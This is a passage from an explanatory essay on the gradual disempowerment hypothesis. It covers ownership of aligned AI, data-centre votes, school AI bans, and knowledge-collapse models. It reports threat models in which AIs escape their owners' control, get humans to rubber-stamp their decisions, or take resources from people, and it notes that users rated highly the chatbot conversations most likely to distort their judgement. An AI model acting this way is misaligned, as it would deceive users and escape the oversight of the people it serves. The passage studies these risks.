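Davidson thinks that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. The danger of an AI takeover or a coup might become obvious only when it was too late, and whoever was behind it would resist attempts to stop it. Gradual disempowerment would give people time to study it as it happened, with better evidence than they have now and help from powerful AI. In the extreme case where everyone stood to lose, everyone would have a strong reason to act.

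The usual reply is that people may lose the means to respond before they need them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on AI and argues that governments must pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Sahoo makes a similar point about procedures for contesting AI decisions, which need experts and auditors who would become scarce as the problem grew.

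In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep rising until shortly before they collapse, so the clearest warning might arrive just as strikes were becoming less effective. Votes would remain effective for longer, as long as people still staffed the courts, the police and the army. Waiting therefore seems reasonable for problems that people could solve with powers AI does not erode, and risky for the rest. Waiting also assumes that people would recognise the harm, but Claude's users often gave high ratings to the conversations most likely to distort their judgement.

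Davidson, arguing against his own view, suggests that even people who saw the danger might fail to agree on a response. Hundreds of laboratory managers, officials and company owners would have to cooperate, and many would have adopted ideologies that justified what they were already doing. Most people would prefer AI that didn't bother them with warnings. Two rival countries might want AI systems to verify that both were keeping a promise, but neither would let the other's system inspect its code and training data without checking that system first. One of the paper's authors adds that parties who would all gain from cooperating can still fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

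Davidson finds this story coherent but unlikely, partly because he expects power to be held by so few people that they could coordinate. This is only limited reassurance for everyone else, who would already have lost most of their influence.

### Data centres and classrooms

Americans were already resisting some effects of AI in late 2026. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They supported restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio held 21 of the votes. Five towns there, including Granville and Piqua, approved outright bans, and four others banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power. In an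 October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

Most of the reported motives for opposing data centres concern their side effects. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, mentions electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over utility bills and pollution, and a years-long campaign by Black environmental organisers. A quiet, clean data centre that generated its own power would answer many of these complaints, and could still run the software that replaces a town's office workers. Companies can also build elsewhere if a town rejects them.

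The votes could restrain disempowerment indirectly. AI companies need land, electricity and permits, so the people who control these have leverage even if nobody needs their labour. Unlike the need for workers, this need grows as companies use more AI. If enough places refused permits, computing power would become more expensive, and firms would have less reason to replace people with AI. A few dozen local measures are unlikely to have that effect nationally, but they show that voters can still overrule a wealthy industry where the law gives them a direct say.

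School bans address the mechanisms more directly. In September 2026, the two largest American school districts announced limits on students' use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York City announced a ban for elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Students who write and reason without AI practise the skills they would later need to supervise it or challenge its advice. In Sahoo's terms, the bans are an attempt to prevent capacity from decaying through disuse.

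Restrictions on AI in schools have limited reach, because students can still use AI at home and a moratorium can end. They also leave employers' incentives unchanged, so a student might learn to judge an AI's work well and then find that no company wants to pay her to do it.

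## Would people still lose influence if AI did what its owners wanted?

People whose skills no company will pay for may still own shares in companies. If people own all AI systems, and those systems do what their owners want, then people collect the profits and give the orders even if AI does the work. This is probably the most serious objection to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, because one can accept nearly all of the hypothesis's claims about automation and still deny that people would lose control.

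The objection assumes that AI is "aligned", meaning that it reliably tries to do what a particular person or group wants. Today's methods don't guarantee this, but the dispute is about what would happen if they did.

### The case for ownership

Critics replying online to the founding paper argue that people could keep their influence even without cooperating. Suppose shareholders, directors and ministers can each ask a capable AI for honest advice before they approve a change in how their company or ministry works. If the AI predicts that the change will leave them powerless, they will vote against it out of self-interest. Shareholders could still receive the profits of an AI-run company, just as they do now, when most have little idea what goes on inside the companies they own. Many people might ignore the advice or never ask for it. But for everyone to lose power, organisations would have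 to mislead even the people who run them, before any of those people thought to ask.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues on economic grounds that human owners would keep their wealth if AI did what they wanted. If AIs earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to its human owners. If they do earn wages, anyone with enough computers can create more AIs, so competition should push their pay down towards the cost of running them and leave them little to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax those wages at over 50% and give the money to people. Davidson expects wealth and power to end up with a few people. But he guesses that a future in which all people lose power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Even if he is right, most people own little, so ownership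 would do little to protect their influence.

### Competition and the "Phase 2" problem

Defenders of the paper answer that owners who insist on staying in charge will lose to owners who don't. One defender described two groups that each have a powerful AI. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B gives the same order but adds that its human members must stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives the week, it will be Group A, but its members will no longer be in charge.

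A critic questioned why only one group would survive, and whether keeping people in charge reduces a group's resources once or slows its growth permanently. Suppose two companies start with equal resources. If the company that keeps people in charge gives up a tenth of its resources at the start but then grows as fast as its rival, it keeps 47% of their combined wealth permanently. If it gives up nothing at the start but grows at 15% a year while its rival grows at 20%, its share falls to about 11% after fifty years and keeps shrinking.

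Davidson points out that owners don't have to oversee their AIs. An owner could let his AIs make as much money as possible without ever consulting him, and compete on equal terms with anyone. Interfering would put him at a competitive disadvantage, since having people check decisions seems to be a recurring cost, but merely owning the AIs would not.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that such an arrangement would last. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (Mowshowitz, 2025) divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, they reach Phase 2, in which AI is better than people at essentially everything and pulls further ahead, and people must find a way to keep effective control of the future. They could fail even if every AI obeys its orders, because competition still favours those who hand over the most control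 to AI.

Mowshowitz adds the premise, unstated in the founding paper, that AI systems will increasingly escape their owners' practical control because autonomous systems are more efficient. He reads the economist Tyler Cowen's response to the paper as assuming that every AI would have an owner who controls it, but he thinks many people will deliberately make AIs independent. He also expects little from rules that require a person to approve important decisions. An AI could find somebody to sign on its behalf, and a supervisor who knows that the AI has better judgement and that she may lose her job for arguing will probably approve.

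Owners who stopped making decisions in this way could still receive the proceeds. An AI that runs a shipping company by itself and pays its owner every quarter leaves her rich and able to buy what she likes. She would lose influence only if the money also stopped reaching her or stopped getting her what she wants. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for corporations that people own and AIs run, suggests that an owner might rationally pay a successful AI a salary by letting it use some of the corporation's assets for its own goals. This could start to divert money from owners, though only a little at first, and only if AIs had goals of their own.

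Ownership could also become a formality. In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit gives the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs in the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money, but now the authority only bears his title. Another reader objected that the monarchy's history looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrender than a gradual loss of power. Opponents beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered this.

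### Who the owners would be

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by an economist and a podcaster (Trammell and Patel, 2025), considers how full automation would affect inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. If all income came from capital, and every kind of capital became equally productive, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

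The real figure would probably be higher. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and houses aren't used to make robots or computer chips. Shares are far more concentrated than wealth as a whole, and stakes in private AI start-ups are even more concentrated.

In the past, the accumulation of capital partly corrected itself. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners bought more tools, each tool earned them less and workers' pay rose. Robots that can swing the hammers would end this correction. Trammell and Patel conclude that, without a global and highly progressive tax on capital, almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the time of the transition or their heirs, and particularly to those who saved the most. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, importing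 equipment that makes their underused workers more productive.

Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, argued in an earlier essay that social mobility would freeze. At present, exceptional talent is hard to buy. Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX existed and funded it better for most of its history, but SpaceX far outperformed it. Talented people are hard to identify, and many care more about a mission than about pay. With AI, anyone who could afford the computing power could copy the best researcher and set it to work on anything. An investment fund could launch hundreds of AI-run start-ups without having to find founders.

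A gifted person without money would then have hardly any way to overtake a rich one. Laine expects AI to affect politics less than other routes to the top, since voters will probably still want human politicians. A basic income could make everybody comfortable without changing this. Technology could still advance quickly while the same families owned it and people's positions stayed fixed.

People who don't own AI would depend on how much the owners cared about them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows why with a model of bargaining between people and AI. In the model, an AI that doesn't care about people leaves them at least as well off as before AI only if their leverage over it exceeds the share of resources they need. Their leverage is the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without their help, plus the fraction they could destroy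 in a conflict. If people need 10% of resources, but the AI would lose 5% of its output without their help and they could destroy another 2% in a conflict, their leverage is 7% and they end up worse off.

Mohseni argues that if AI remains an obedient tool, everyone else will be bargaining with the people who control it, and the outcome will depend on how much those people care about the rest. Some people would do much better than others. In one computed example, a small group that controls something the AI depends on stays better off than before until the AI is almost independent, while the rest of the population needs the AI to care about them much earlier. Obedient AI would therefore keep someone in control, but most people may have no more leverage than they would over an indifferent machine.

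### Would the owners keep what they own?

Laine expects today's owners to keep their lead, but the AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks they could lose it, as the landowning aristocracy did in the Industrial Revolution. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025), Millidge notes that the aristocracy started with most of the capital and political power, at a time when railways and factories needed huge investments. Within 100 to 200 years it had at most a minor role, even in many countries that had no violent revolution.

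One reason is that capital changed form. Factories could earn more than farmland and expand much faster, so industrialists who began with a single factory overtook families with great estates. Owners couldn't protect themselves by buying a little of everything, because most growth came from new firms, many of which needed little outside money. Even today no fund holds a stake in every start-up. Investors also can't predict which ventures will succeed, so they can't set terms that capture all the profit, and founders and managers keep some of it.

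Readers of the essay disputed the history. One said that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, and another that this overlooks the noble families that disappeared. A more important reply was that the industrialists and workers of the time worked for themselves. If AI is aligned with its owners, it is as if the aristocrats' share of the capital had come with an equal share of the industrialists and workers, all devoted to enriching them. The comparison therefore points to a danger for human owners as a group only if many AIs work for themselves. Otherwise it shows how some human owners could displace others.

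Property is also worth something only while somebody enforces the owner's claim to it. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Mowshowitz objects that they assume, without saying so, that people will remain the main owners and that property rights will hold indefinitely, even for whole galaxies. He observes that groups with great wealth but little other power have often had their wealth taken from them. People would be in that position if they owned everything but were not needed in the economy or the army.

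Davidson asked why this would be worse than today, when the state already enforces property rights. One answer was that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on savings may starve without them. Davidson suggests that the state could give everybody money, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the income, so that it would no longer have to redistribute money every year. But a later government could still repeal the law or seize the funds, and the intelligence curse is a reason to expect less restraint from a government that doesn't need its citizens. Mohseni makes the same point about law in general. Laws that still bind the powerful would protect people, but whoever enforced those laws would have to care about the people they protect.

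### Can goodness compete?

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values could still lose out even if people kept their property and their AIs obeyed them perfectly. His concern was that competition rewards power, while good people also care about things besides power.

Carlsmith thinks human labour will become uncompetitive, but that human values could still direct what AI workers do. Similarly, parents who hire a security guard for their children don't do the guarding, but their values determine what the guard protects.

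Some kinds of competition leave everyone worse off. Two countries in an arms race, for example, would both gain from a binding agreement to keep smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Good values are at no special disadvantage in such a race, because the less scrupulous country is wasting money too. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make binding agreements easier.

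A harder problem arises if ruthlessness itself is an advantage. In principle, a kind person can gain resources the same way a selfish rival does, and differ only in how she eventually spends them. Carlsmith takes this idea, known as strategy stealing, from Christiano. If it always worked, people with good values could keep their share of the world's resources, but Carlsmith suspects it often fails. A kind person may refuse to lie or steal, or the winning strategy may involve suffering that only she minds. She may also have fragile human bodies to protect, or lose time checking whether she is making a mistake.

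Carlsmith's extreme example is an agent like a locust, which wants only to grow and consume. It would burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, while anyone who wanted to use the galaxy would hold back. No agreement can solve this, because the locust doesn't regard the burning as a waste. People would have to prevent such agents from arising, or limit how fast anyone could grow. Carlsmith is frightened by how much central control this would take. He also isn't sure how bad a world of locusts would be, since it would still need great intelligence and might contain conscious beings. He considers limits on technological progress among other measures, so a society could choose to stall progress to protect its values.

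The talk is abstract, and nobody has measured how much of an advantage ruthlessness would give. But it reveals a gap in the case for ownership. Aligned AI would serve a reckless owner as faithfully as a considerate one, and if reckless owners grew rich faster, they would end up with most of the wealth.

### Would a peaceful loss of power be bad?

Some people accept that humanity will lose relative power and think this could be good. One reader who commented on Millidge's essay drew a different lesson from the aristocracy, arguing that many aristocrats gained personally from industrialisation and some became industrialists. The reader suggested that AIs might deserve a share of the future, as children do when they grow up. Another reader asked whether this was just "advance capitulation to whoever takes over", since people who adopted the winner's values could approve of any outcome.

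The comparison depends on AIs having interests that matter morally. Commoners had such interests, so somebody benefited when nobles lost power. If AIs have no experiences, it is much less clear that anybody would benefit from their gaining power. The comparison also depends on people staying safe without power. A nobleman who lost his estate could look for a job, but people replaced by AI could not.

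Davidson defends handing decisions to AI for people's own good. He considers people selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares leaving them in charge with letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He thinks aligned AI could do better in all three respects, so refusing to give it control could be "a grave mistake". On this view, people have control if they get the results they want, even if AI makes the choices, much as a patient gains control over an illness by letting a surgeon operate.

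Davidson's argument applies only to AI that people have strong evidence to trust, and it depends on whose wishes the AI serves. Kulveit gives the example of a government's AI. Politicians might end up rubber-stamping its decisions if it served the state as an institution, while the country would become a personal dictatorship if it served the president. Davidson's remedy is to give everyone an AI that represents their political interests. This would work only if people chose honest AI representatives over flattering ones and the state listened to those representatives.

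Kulveit and colleagues object most to people losing influence permanently. Even if living standards never fell, most of the economy might end up running calculations that no person understands, for purposes that no person cares about. People could never redirect those resources to anything they valued, and an enormous amount of human potential would be lost. That loss might be outweighed if AIs used the resources for something worthwhile. But if the calculations were worthless, humanity would have lost nearly everything it could have achieved, even if people lived comfortably.

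To get from lost influence to extinction, Kulveit and colleagues add that people need substantial resources, which a system with no use for people could put to other purposes. One critic estimates that feeding everyone costs only about 1% of the world's output, and would cost a smaller share of a richer economy. Keeping everyone as comfortable as they are now would cost far more. Mohseni agrees that growth makes it cheap to keep people alive, but points out that this doesn't give anyone a reason to do so. An AI that neither needs, fears nor cares about people still gives up a little by leaving them land to farm, and if no amount of resources can satisfy its goals, it has a reason to take that land too. If AI obeys its owners, though, one sufficiently powerful owner who wanted other people to live would be enough to prevent extinction. Extinction is therefore the least convincing part of the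 case when AI is aligned, and lasting dependence on a few owners is much more plausible.

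## Could reliance on AI drain the knowledge that people share?

An owner who asks an obedient AI for honest advice still has to know enough to understand the answer. Other people worked out most of what she knows and passed it on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which giving people good AI advice drains the knowledge they share.

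In the new model's extreme case, called knowledge collapse, people's general knowledge falls to zero. Peterson (2025) had already used the phrase differently in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, to mean a narrowing of knowledge towards the most typical answers. The new model's result depends on several conditions, some of them doubtful, but social media posts soon presented it as proof that AI will destroy human knowledge.

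### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

Suppose a farmer finds brown spots on her tomatoes. To save the crop, she needs general knowledge, which is useful to a whole community, such as which strains of blight are going around and what kills them. She also needs context-specific knowledge, such as which of her rows are wet and which she planted late. If she investigates, she learns some of both, and what she learns about blight also helps every grower she talks to.

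Acemoglu and colleagues assume that learning always produces general and context-specific knowledge together, but that people learn only to help with their own case. Each person is one of so many that her contribution to general knowledge brings her no noticeable benefit. They also assume that the two kinds are complements, meaning that each is worth more with the other. For example, knowing which rows are wet is more useful to a farmer who also knows what blight does in wet soil. The model uses an extreme version of this assumption, in which context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge.

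Agentic AI acts or recommends actions for a user's particular situation, instead of only answering general questions. It might tell the farmer to spray the northern rows on Tuesday. She then has less reason to investigate the problem herself. She saves her crop and a morning's work, but her neighbours learn nothing from her. Every farmer who does this is better off that year. The harm comes later, when a new strain arrives and fewer people have studied the old ones.

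In the formal model, each person makes two guesses, one about the general facts and one about her own case, and gets the full reward only if both are close enough to the truth. AI helps with the second guess, at a fixed level of accuracy, but not with the first. People live for one period and inherit whatever general knowledge their community has pooled.

### How the stock of knowledge changes

The stock of general knowledge moves from one period to the next according to this equation:

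1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λEₜ) + Σ²

- X is the stock of general knowledge. It measures the precision of the community's best estimate, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. If X is 1, the typical error is one unit, and if X is 0.01, it is ten units.
- t is the number of the period.
- E is the community's total learning effort, or the effort per person times the number of people who share what they learn.
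- λ is the amount of general knowledge that each unit of effort yields.
- Σ² is the variance of the change in the general facts from one period to the next, as when new diseases, tools or laws appear.

Effort adds to the stock of knowledge, and then part of that stock goes out of date as the world changes. With λ and Σ² both set to one, an effort of 0.5 holds the stock steady at 0.5. If effort drops to 0.1, the stock falls to 0.375. If people stop learning, it falls from 0.5 to 0.33, then 0.25, then 0.2, and approaches zero ever more slowly. The stock can never exceed 1, because even if people knew everything today, some of their knowledge would be out of date tomorrow.

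People who inherit a lot of general knowledge put more effort into learning, because they can make better use of what they find out about their own case. More accurate AI reduces that effort.

### When zero becomes a trap

In the basic model, more accurate AI always lowers the level at which a community's stock of knowledge settles. How bad the outcome can get depends on the effort elasticity, or how sharply people cut their learning effort when the reward for it falls. A 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about 19% if the elasticity is 2, and by about 41% if it is 5.

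If the elasticity is below 4, a community that starts with any amount of general knowledge ends up at the same positive steady state. AI lowers that steady state, but drives it to zero only if the AI's accuracy grows without limit.

If the elasticity is above 4, zero knowledge is also a stable steady state. As long as the AI is not too accurate, there is another stable state with plenty of knowledge, and a tipping point between the two. A community keeps its knowledge only if it starts above the tipping point, and otherwise loses all of it. Better AI lowers the knowledge-rich state and raises the tipping point. At some level of accuracy the two meet and disappear, leaving zero as the only steady state. The knowledge-rich state is still well above zero when it disappears, so a small improvement in AI could set off a very large loss. Just below this threshold, people become worse informed about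 their own cases as the AI improves, because their effort falls faster than its advice gets better.

The number 4 comes from comparing two quantities in a community that has almost no knowledge left. If the stock of knowledge (X) is 0.01 and the constants are set to one, people have about an 8% chance of guessing the general facts closely enough. Keeping the stock at that level takes an effort of roughly X², or 0.0001, which is small because little knowledge is left to go out of date.

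The effort people put into learning depends on its burden, which is proportional to effort raised to a power α. The closer α is to 1, the more slowly the burden of each extra hour of study rises, and the more sharply people respond to a change in the reward. The elasticity of effort with respect to the reward is 1/(α − 1). When the stock of shared knowledge, X, is small, the chance of a good guess about the general facts and the reward for learning about one's own case are both proportional to the square root of X. Effort is therefore roughly proportional to X raised to half the elasticity.

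| | α = 1.2 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort elasticity | 5 | 2 |
| Effort needed to keep the stock at 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Effort people supply | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Stock in the next period | 0.0099 | 0.0196 |

With the higher elasticity, people supply a tenth of the effort needed to maintain the stock of shared knowledge, and it decays. With the lower one, they supply a hundred times the effort needed, and the stock nearly doubles. Whenever the stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter of its previous level. The effort supplied falls to a half if the elasticity is 2, to a quarter if it is 4, matching the fall in the effort needed, and to less than a fifth if it is 5.

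This boundary depends on how effort affects shared knowledge. In one extension, halving everyone's effort reduces the flow of general knowledge by less than half. If the flow drops by about 30%, the trap appears only at elasticities above 8.

The AI's accuracy does not affect which column a community is in. With an elasticity above 4, zero shared knowledge is a trap even without AI, and AI only makes it easier to fall into. There is reason to doubt that elasticities are usually this high, because people built up medicine and metalworking from next to nothing, which a community in this trap could not have done. Either learning is less elastic than that, or people have motives to learn that the model leaves out.

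### Welfare and the value of advice

More accurate AI improves people's decisions directly, but the benefit shrinks once the advice is already good. It also reduces general knowledge, and the harm grows as that knowledge runs down. Under a mild condition, long-run welfare therefore rises with AI accuracy up to a point and then falls. For elasticities above 4, the accuracy that maximizes welfare is always below the collapse threshold. In a very large community with α at 1.2, it is about 83% of the threshold.

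In the model, welfare is zero when shared knowledge is zero, however good the AI is. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the Stone Center, which published the model, explains that people can't apply tailored information well without understanding the broader context. That is true of a doctor who has a patient's full test results but doesn't know what causes the disease, though it is much less true of the patient, who gets better if she takes the right pill, even without understanding the disease.

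The assumption that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge affects both welfare and whether general knowledge can disappear entirely. If personal advice had even a little value on its own, so would learning about one's own case, and people would always have some reason to do it. They would pick up some general knowledge along the way, so the stock could fall very low but never to zero. An AI that carries out the whole decision, such as one that diagnoses the blight and sends a drone to spray it, fits this assumption less well than one that only recommends.

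### A frontier that keeps moving

Knowledge collapse is different from a stall in technological progress. In the model, the general facts change by the same average amount in every period, whatever people do. New diseases, medicines and financial products keep appearing after collapse, but people can no longer keep track of them. Acemoglu and colleagues do not say who invents the new medicines and financial products.

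Knowledge can collapse in the model only if the world keeps changing. If it stopped changing, Σ² would be zero, nothing people knew would go out of date, and their stock of knowledge could never fall. A stall would therefore protect people's knowledge in the model, but real people also die and forget, and their children don't automatically inherit everything they knew.

A collapse of shared knowledge would stall technological progress only if invention depended on what people in general know. Even then, fewer inventions would give people less to keep up with, which might slow the collapse. People in the model still make every decision, but they can't use the excellent advice they get.

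In the basic model, the AI's accuracy also stays constant even when nobody is producing knowledge for it to learn from. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes a similar dilemma with a different cause. In that paper, AI gets worse by training on its own output, so using it can make sense for each person but leave everyone worse off.

### AI that adds to the stock

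Acemoglu and colleagues drop the assumption that only people produce general knowledge in an extension on "synthetic data", meaning data that AI generates itself. They think it can yield real discoveries where a computer can check the answer, as in games, the search for faster algorithms, and mathematical proof. The extension adds a fixed amount s to the stock each period:

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λEₜ + s) + Σ²

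Zero is then no longer a steady state, because knowledge flows in even when nobody studies. Depending on s, the "positive floor" could be anywhere from almost no knowledge to almost complete knowledge. With no human effort and the other constants set to one, an s of 0.0001 would hold the stock at 0.01, an s of 0.1 at 0.27, and an s of 10 at 0.92, out of a maximum of 1.

In this extension, more accurate personal advice still lowers the stock of knowledge, but only because s stays the same while the advice improves. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critique of the model, that better AI would also discover more. They point to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. AI can also increase what the public gets from human effort, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into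 a published report. If these contributions grow fast enough, better AI could raise the stock.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a similar case in another extension of their model, where more capable AI also pools people's knowledge better. Even if pooling improves exponentially with the AI's accuracy, it doesn't preserve the stock of shared knowledge when the exponential rate is too low. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how fast AI's contribution grows compared with how fast people stop learning.

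The extension on synthetic data also assumes that whatever AI discovers is added directly to the stock of knowledge that everybody inherits. A discovery that no person reads or understands would not be part of people's general knowledge, though other AI systems might build on it.

### The missing measurement

Kallel and El Louadi mainly object that nobody has measured the effort elasticity, on which everything else depends. It probably varies widely. Doctors and engineers can't just stop learning, because they need licences, can face lawsuits and have reputations to lose. Somebody choosing a pension plan has no such pressure and might stop reading about pensions as soon as an app makes the choice. Knowledge might therefore collapse in some fields but not in others. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that compulsory training makes effort less elastic.

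Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams or firms that receive AI assistants at different times, and counting what their members contribute in public, such as documentation and shared solutions. Researchers would have to separate people who contribute less from people who stop contributing, since the critics expect the second group to matter more. They would also have to check whether discussion had moved somewhere private. Such a move may explain some of the best-known sign of decline, a drop of about a quarter in questions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. The study's results could not be compared directly with the threshold of 4, because they would show how contributions respond to AI, while the threshold concerns how effort responds to its reward.

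Another objection is that people may redirect the effort they save. The farmer who no longer has to diagnose blight might test a new variety instead and tell her neighbours how it went. In the model, she can't use the saved time to learn. If people regularly moved their effort to harder problems and shared the results, general knowledge could grow, and Kallel and El Louadi say that the mechanism would then fail outright. Workplace studies show that AI saves people time, but not whether they use that time for anything that benefits the public.

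The critics also note that similar warnings go back to Socrates, who feared that writing would weaken memory. They give this precedent some weight, but accept that agentic AI differs from writing because it can replace people's reasoning as well as store the results.

One of their proposed tests does not apply to the original model. They expect AI advice to get worse in fields that have passed the threshold, and would count continued good advice as evidence against the theory. This prediction comes from their own simplified version, in which AI relies on human knowledge. In the basic model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the advice stays accurate throughout the collapse.

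### Grandmothers

In the model, everyone is effectively the same age and learns for the same selfish reason. Robbins (2026) objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this leaves out the people who have always passed knowledge on. In every human population that anthropologists have studied, roughly a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive. They use what they learned over decades to help their children and grandchildren. Retired surgeons and senior engineers can play a similar role. They teach because they care about the people who depend on them, or about their own reputation, so an AI that answers a beginner's questions doesn't remove their motive.

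Mathematically, these teachers have the same effect as synthetic data. They still add to the stock when beginners stop trying, so zero is no longer a steady state. With the constants set to one, even a steady contribution of 0.01 would keep the stock at about 0.095, nearly a tenth of the maximum.

Robbins is right that this removes the trap at zero, but knowledge at a tenth of its maximum is still poor. The argument also assumes a supply of experienced teachers. Teaching adds to the stock of knowledge only if teachers keep up with a changing world and somebody listens to them. A retired surgeon can pass on forty years of practice because a hospital once let her practise. Robbins proposes senior posts in medicine, law, engineering and education for people who would check AI's output over long periods and use its mistakes to improve standards. Filling those posts in thirty years' time would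 require a new generation of experts.

### Better pooling or worse advice

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest two ways to prevent a collapse. One is to pool human knowledge better, through open repositories, professional networks or public forums. When more people share what they learn, each person starts with more knowledge, which makes learning about their own case more valuable, so they put in more effort. In the basic model, better pooling always raises both the stock of knowledge and welfare, and it lowers the tipping point.

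The gains shrink as communities grow, however. For very large communities, the AI accuracy they can withstand grows only with the logarithm of the number of people sharing knowledge, so going from a thousand people to a million helps about as much as going from a million to a billion.

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that whether AI helps to pool people's knowledge depends on how it is done. Local systems that learn from nearby or specialised data reliably improve what people learn, but replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse in at least one respect. One chatbot that everybody consults would therefore be a poor substitute for many separate communities of experts. A system that updates too quickly also can't be relied on to improve learning.

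Pooling knowledge also requires funding. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer (2026) argues that markets reward predictions about individuals, which companies can sell, far more than checking and explaining, which benefit everyone. Universities and public agencies could maintain shared knowledge instead. Fetzer expects the United States to resist such reforms because much of its economic power comes from finance, advertising and online platforms that profit from private information. That expectation is a conjecture about motives, but the point about markets follows from the model, in which nobody earns anything by adding to general knowledge.

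The other remedy is to make AI advice deliberately less precise. A regulator would require companies to add random errors, so that the farmer's AI might name the right week to spray but not the right day. The Stone Center describes a two-phase policy. A temporary moratorium on agentic AI would make people rely on their own learning until the stock of knowledge recovered, and a permanent cap would then hold accuracy at the level best for welfare. If the stock is high to begin with, the cap alone is enough.

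The moratorium works only while the stock of shared knowledge is above the tipping point that would exist without AI. Below that point, people put in too little effort to rebuild the knowledge even without AI, so a complete ban would not bring it back. A society that waited for clear proof of collapse might therefore impose the moratorium too late.

The case for the policy also depends on how much weight is given to harm during the moratorium. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an endless future, so harm during a temporary moratorium counts for nothing. In medicine, a moratorium would mean years of worse diagnoses. A government that gave the affected patients any weight would want much better evidence of a coming collapse before it acted.

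Kallel and El Louadi consider the cap politically unworkable because no company wants to make its own product worse, and a country that imposed a cap alone would fall behind the others. They accept that individual professions could regulate AI advice, much as they already regulate human advice, or require warnings like those on medicine packets. They prefer better pooling because a single country or profession can start on its own, and because it does some good even if the elasticity is low.

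### Ide's missing apprentices

Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they can't fully write it down and others have to learn it by working with them. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models what happens to this knowledge when machines take over entry-level work. In an extreme example, MacKenzie and Spinardi, whom Ide cites, argue from the British and Soviet experience that losing one generation of skilled engineers could come close to "disinventing" nuclear weapons, because their successors would have to work out much of the craft again.

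In Ide's model, everyone spends one period as a novice and the next as an expert. Experts need help with routine tasks and can use either novices or machines. A novice who does these tasks works alongside experts and picks up their skills. When she becomes an expert, her skill equals the best she has seen or the level her own new idea gives her, whichever is higher. The economy grows as good practice spreads and as people have new ideas.

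Novices accept low wages because they learn on the job. But most have no savings, so they can't pay an expert to take them on when a machine would be cheaper. Experts therefore automate work that would have been worth more to the next generation as training. The economy ends up in one of three conditions:

| | Cost of machines | Work for novices | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full learning | High | All routine tasks | Fastest |
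| Constrained learning | Moderate | Some routine tasks | Slower |
| Learning breakdown | Low | Too few to pass on the skills | None |

An economy that starts with too little skill can end in a breakdown even if machines are not especially cheap. Experts have less to teach, so novices want higher wages, which makes machines more attractive and leaves the next experts with even less to teach. Once the skills are gone, cheaper machines make everyone better off because there is hardly any training left to lose, so nobody would have an immediate reason to go back.

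Ide estimates how much entry-level automation could slow American growth with this formula:

Loss = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Ide assumes that the growth rate before automation (g) is 2%, that 65% of growth comes from passing on tacit skill (x), that people spend 20 years at each career stage (T), and that the measure of how much experts differ in skill (θ) is 0.5. If machines take over 5% of entry-level tasks (a), annual growth is about 0.05 percentage points lower. If they take over 30%, it is about 0.35 points lower. In the 30% case, output is 7% to 12% higher within a decade than it would have been without automation, but 16% to 20% lower after a century.

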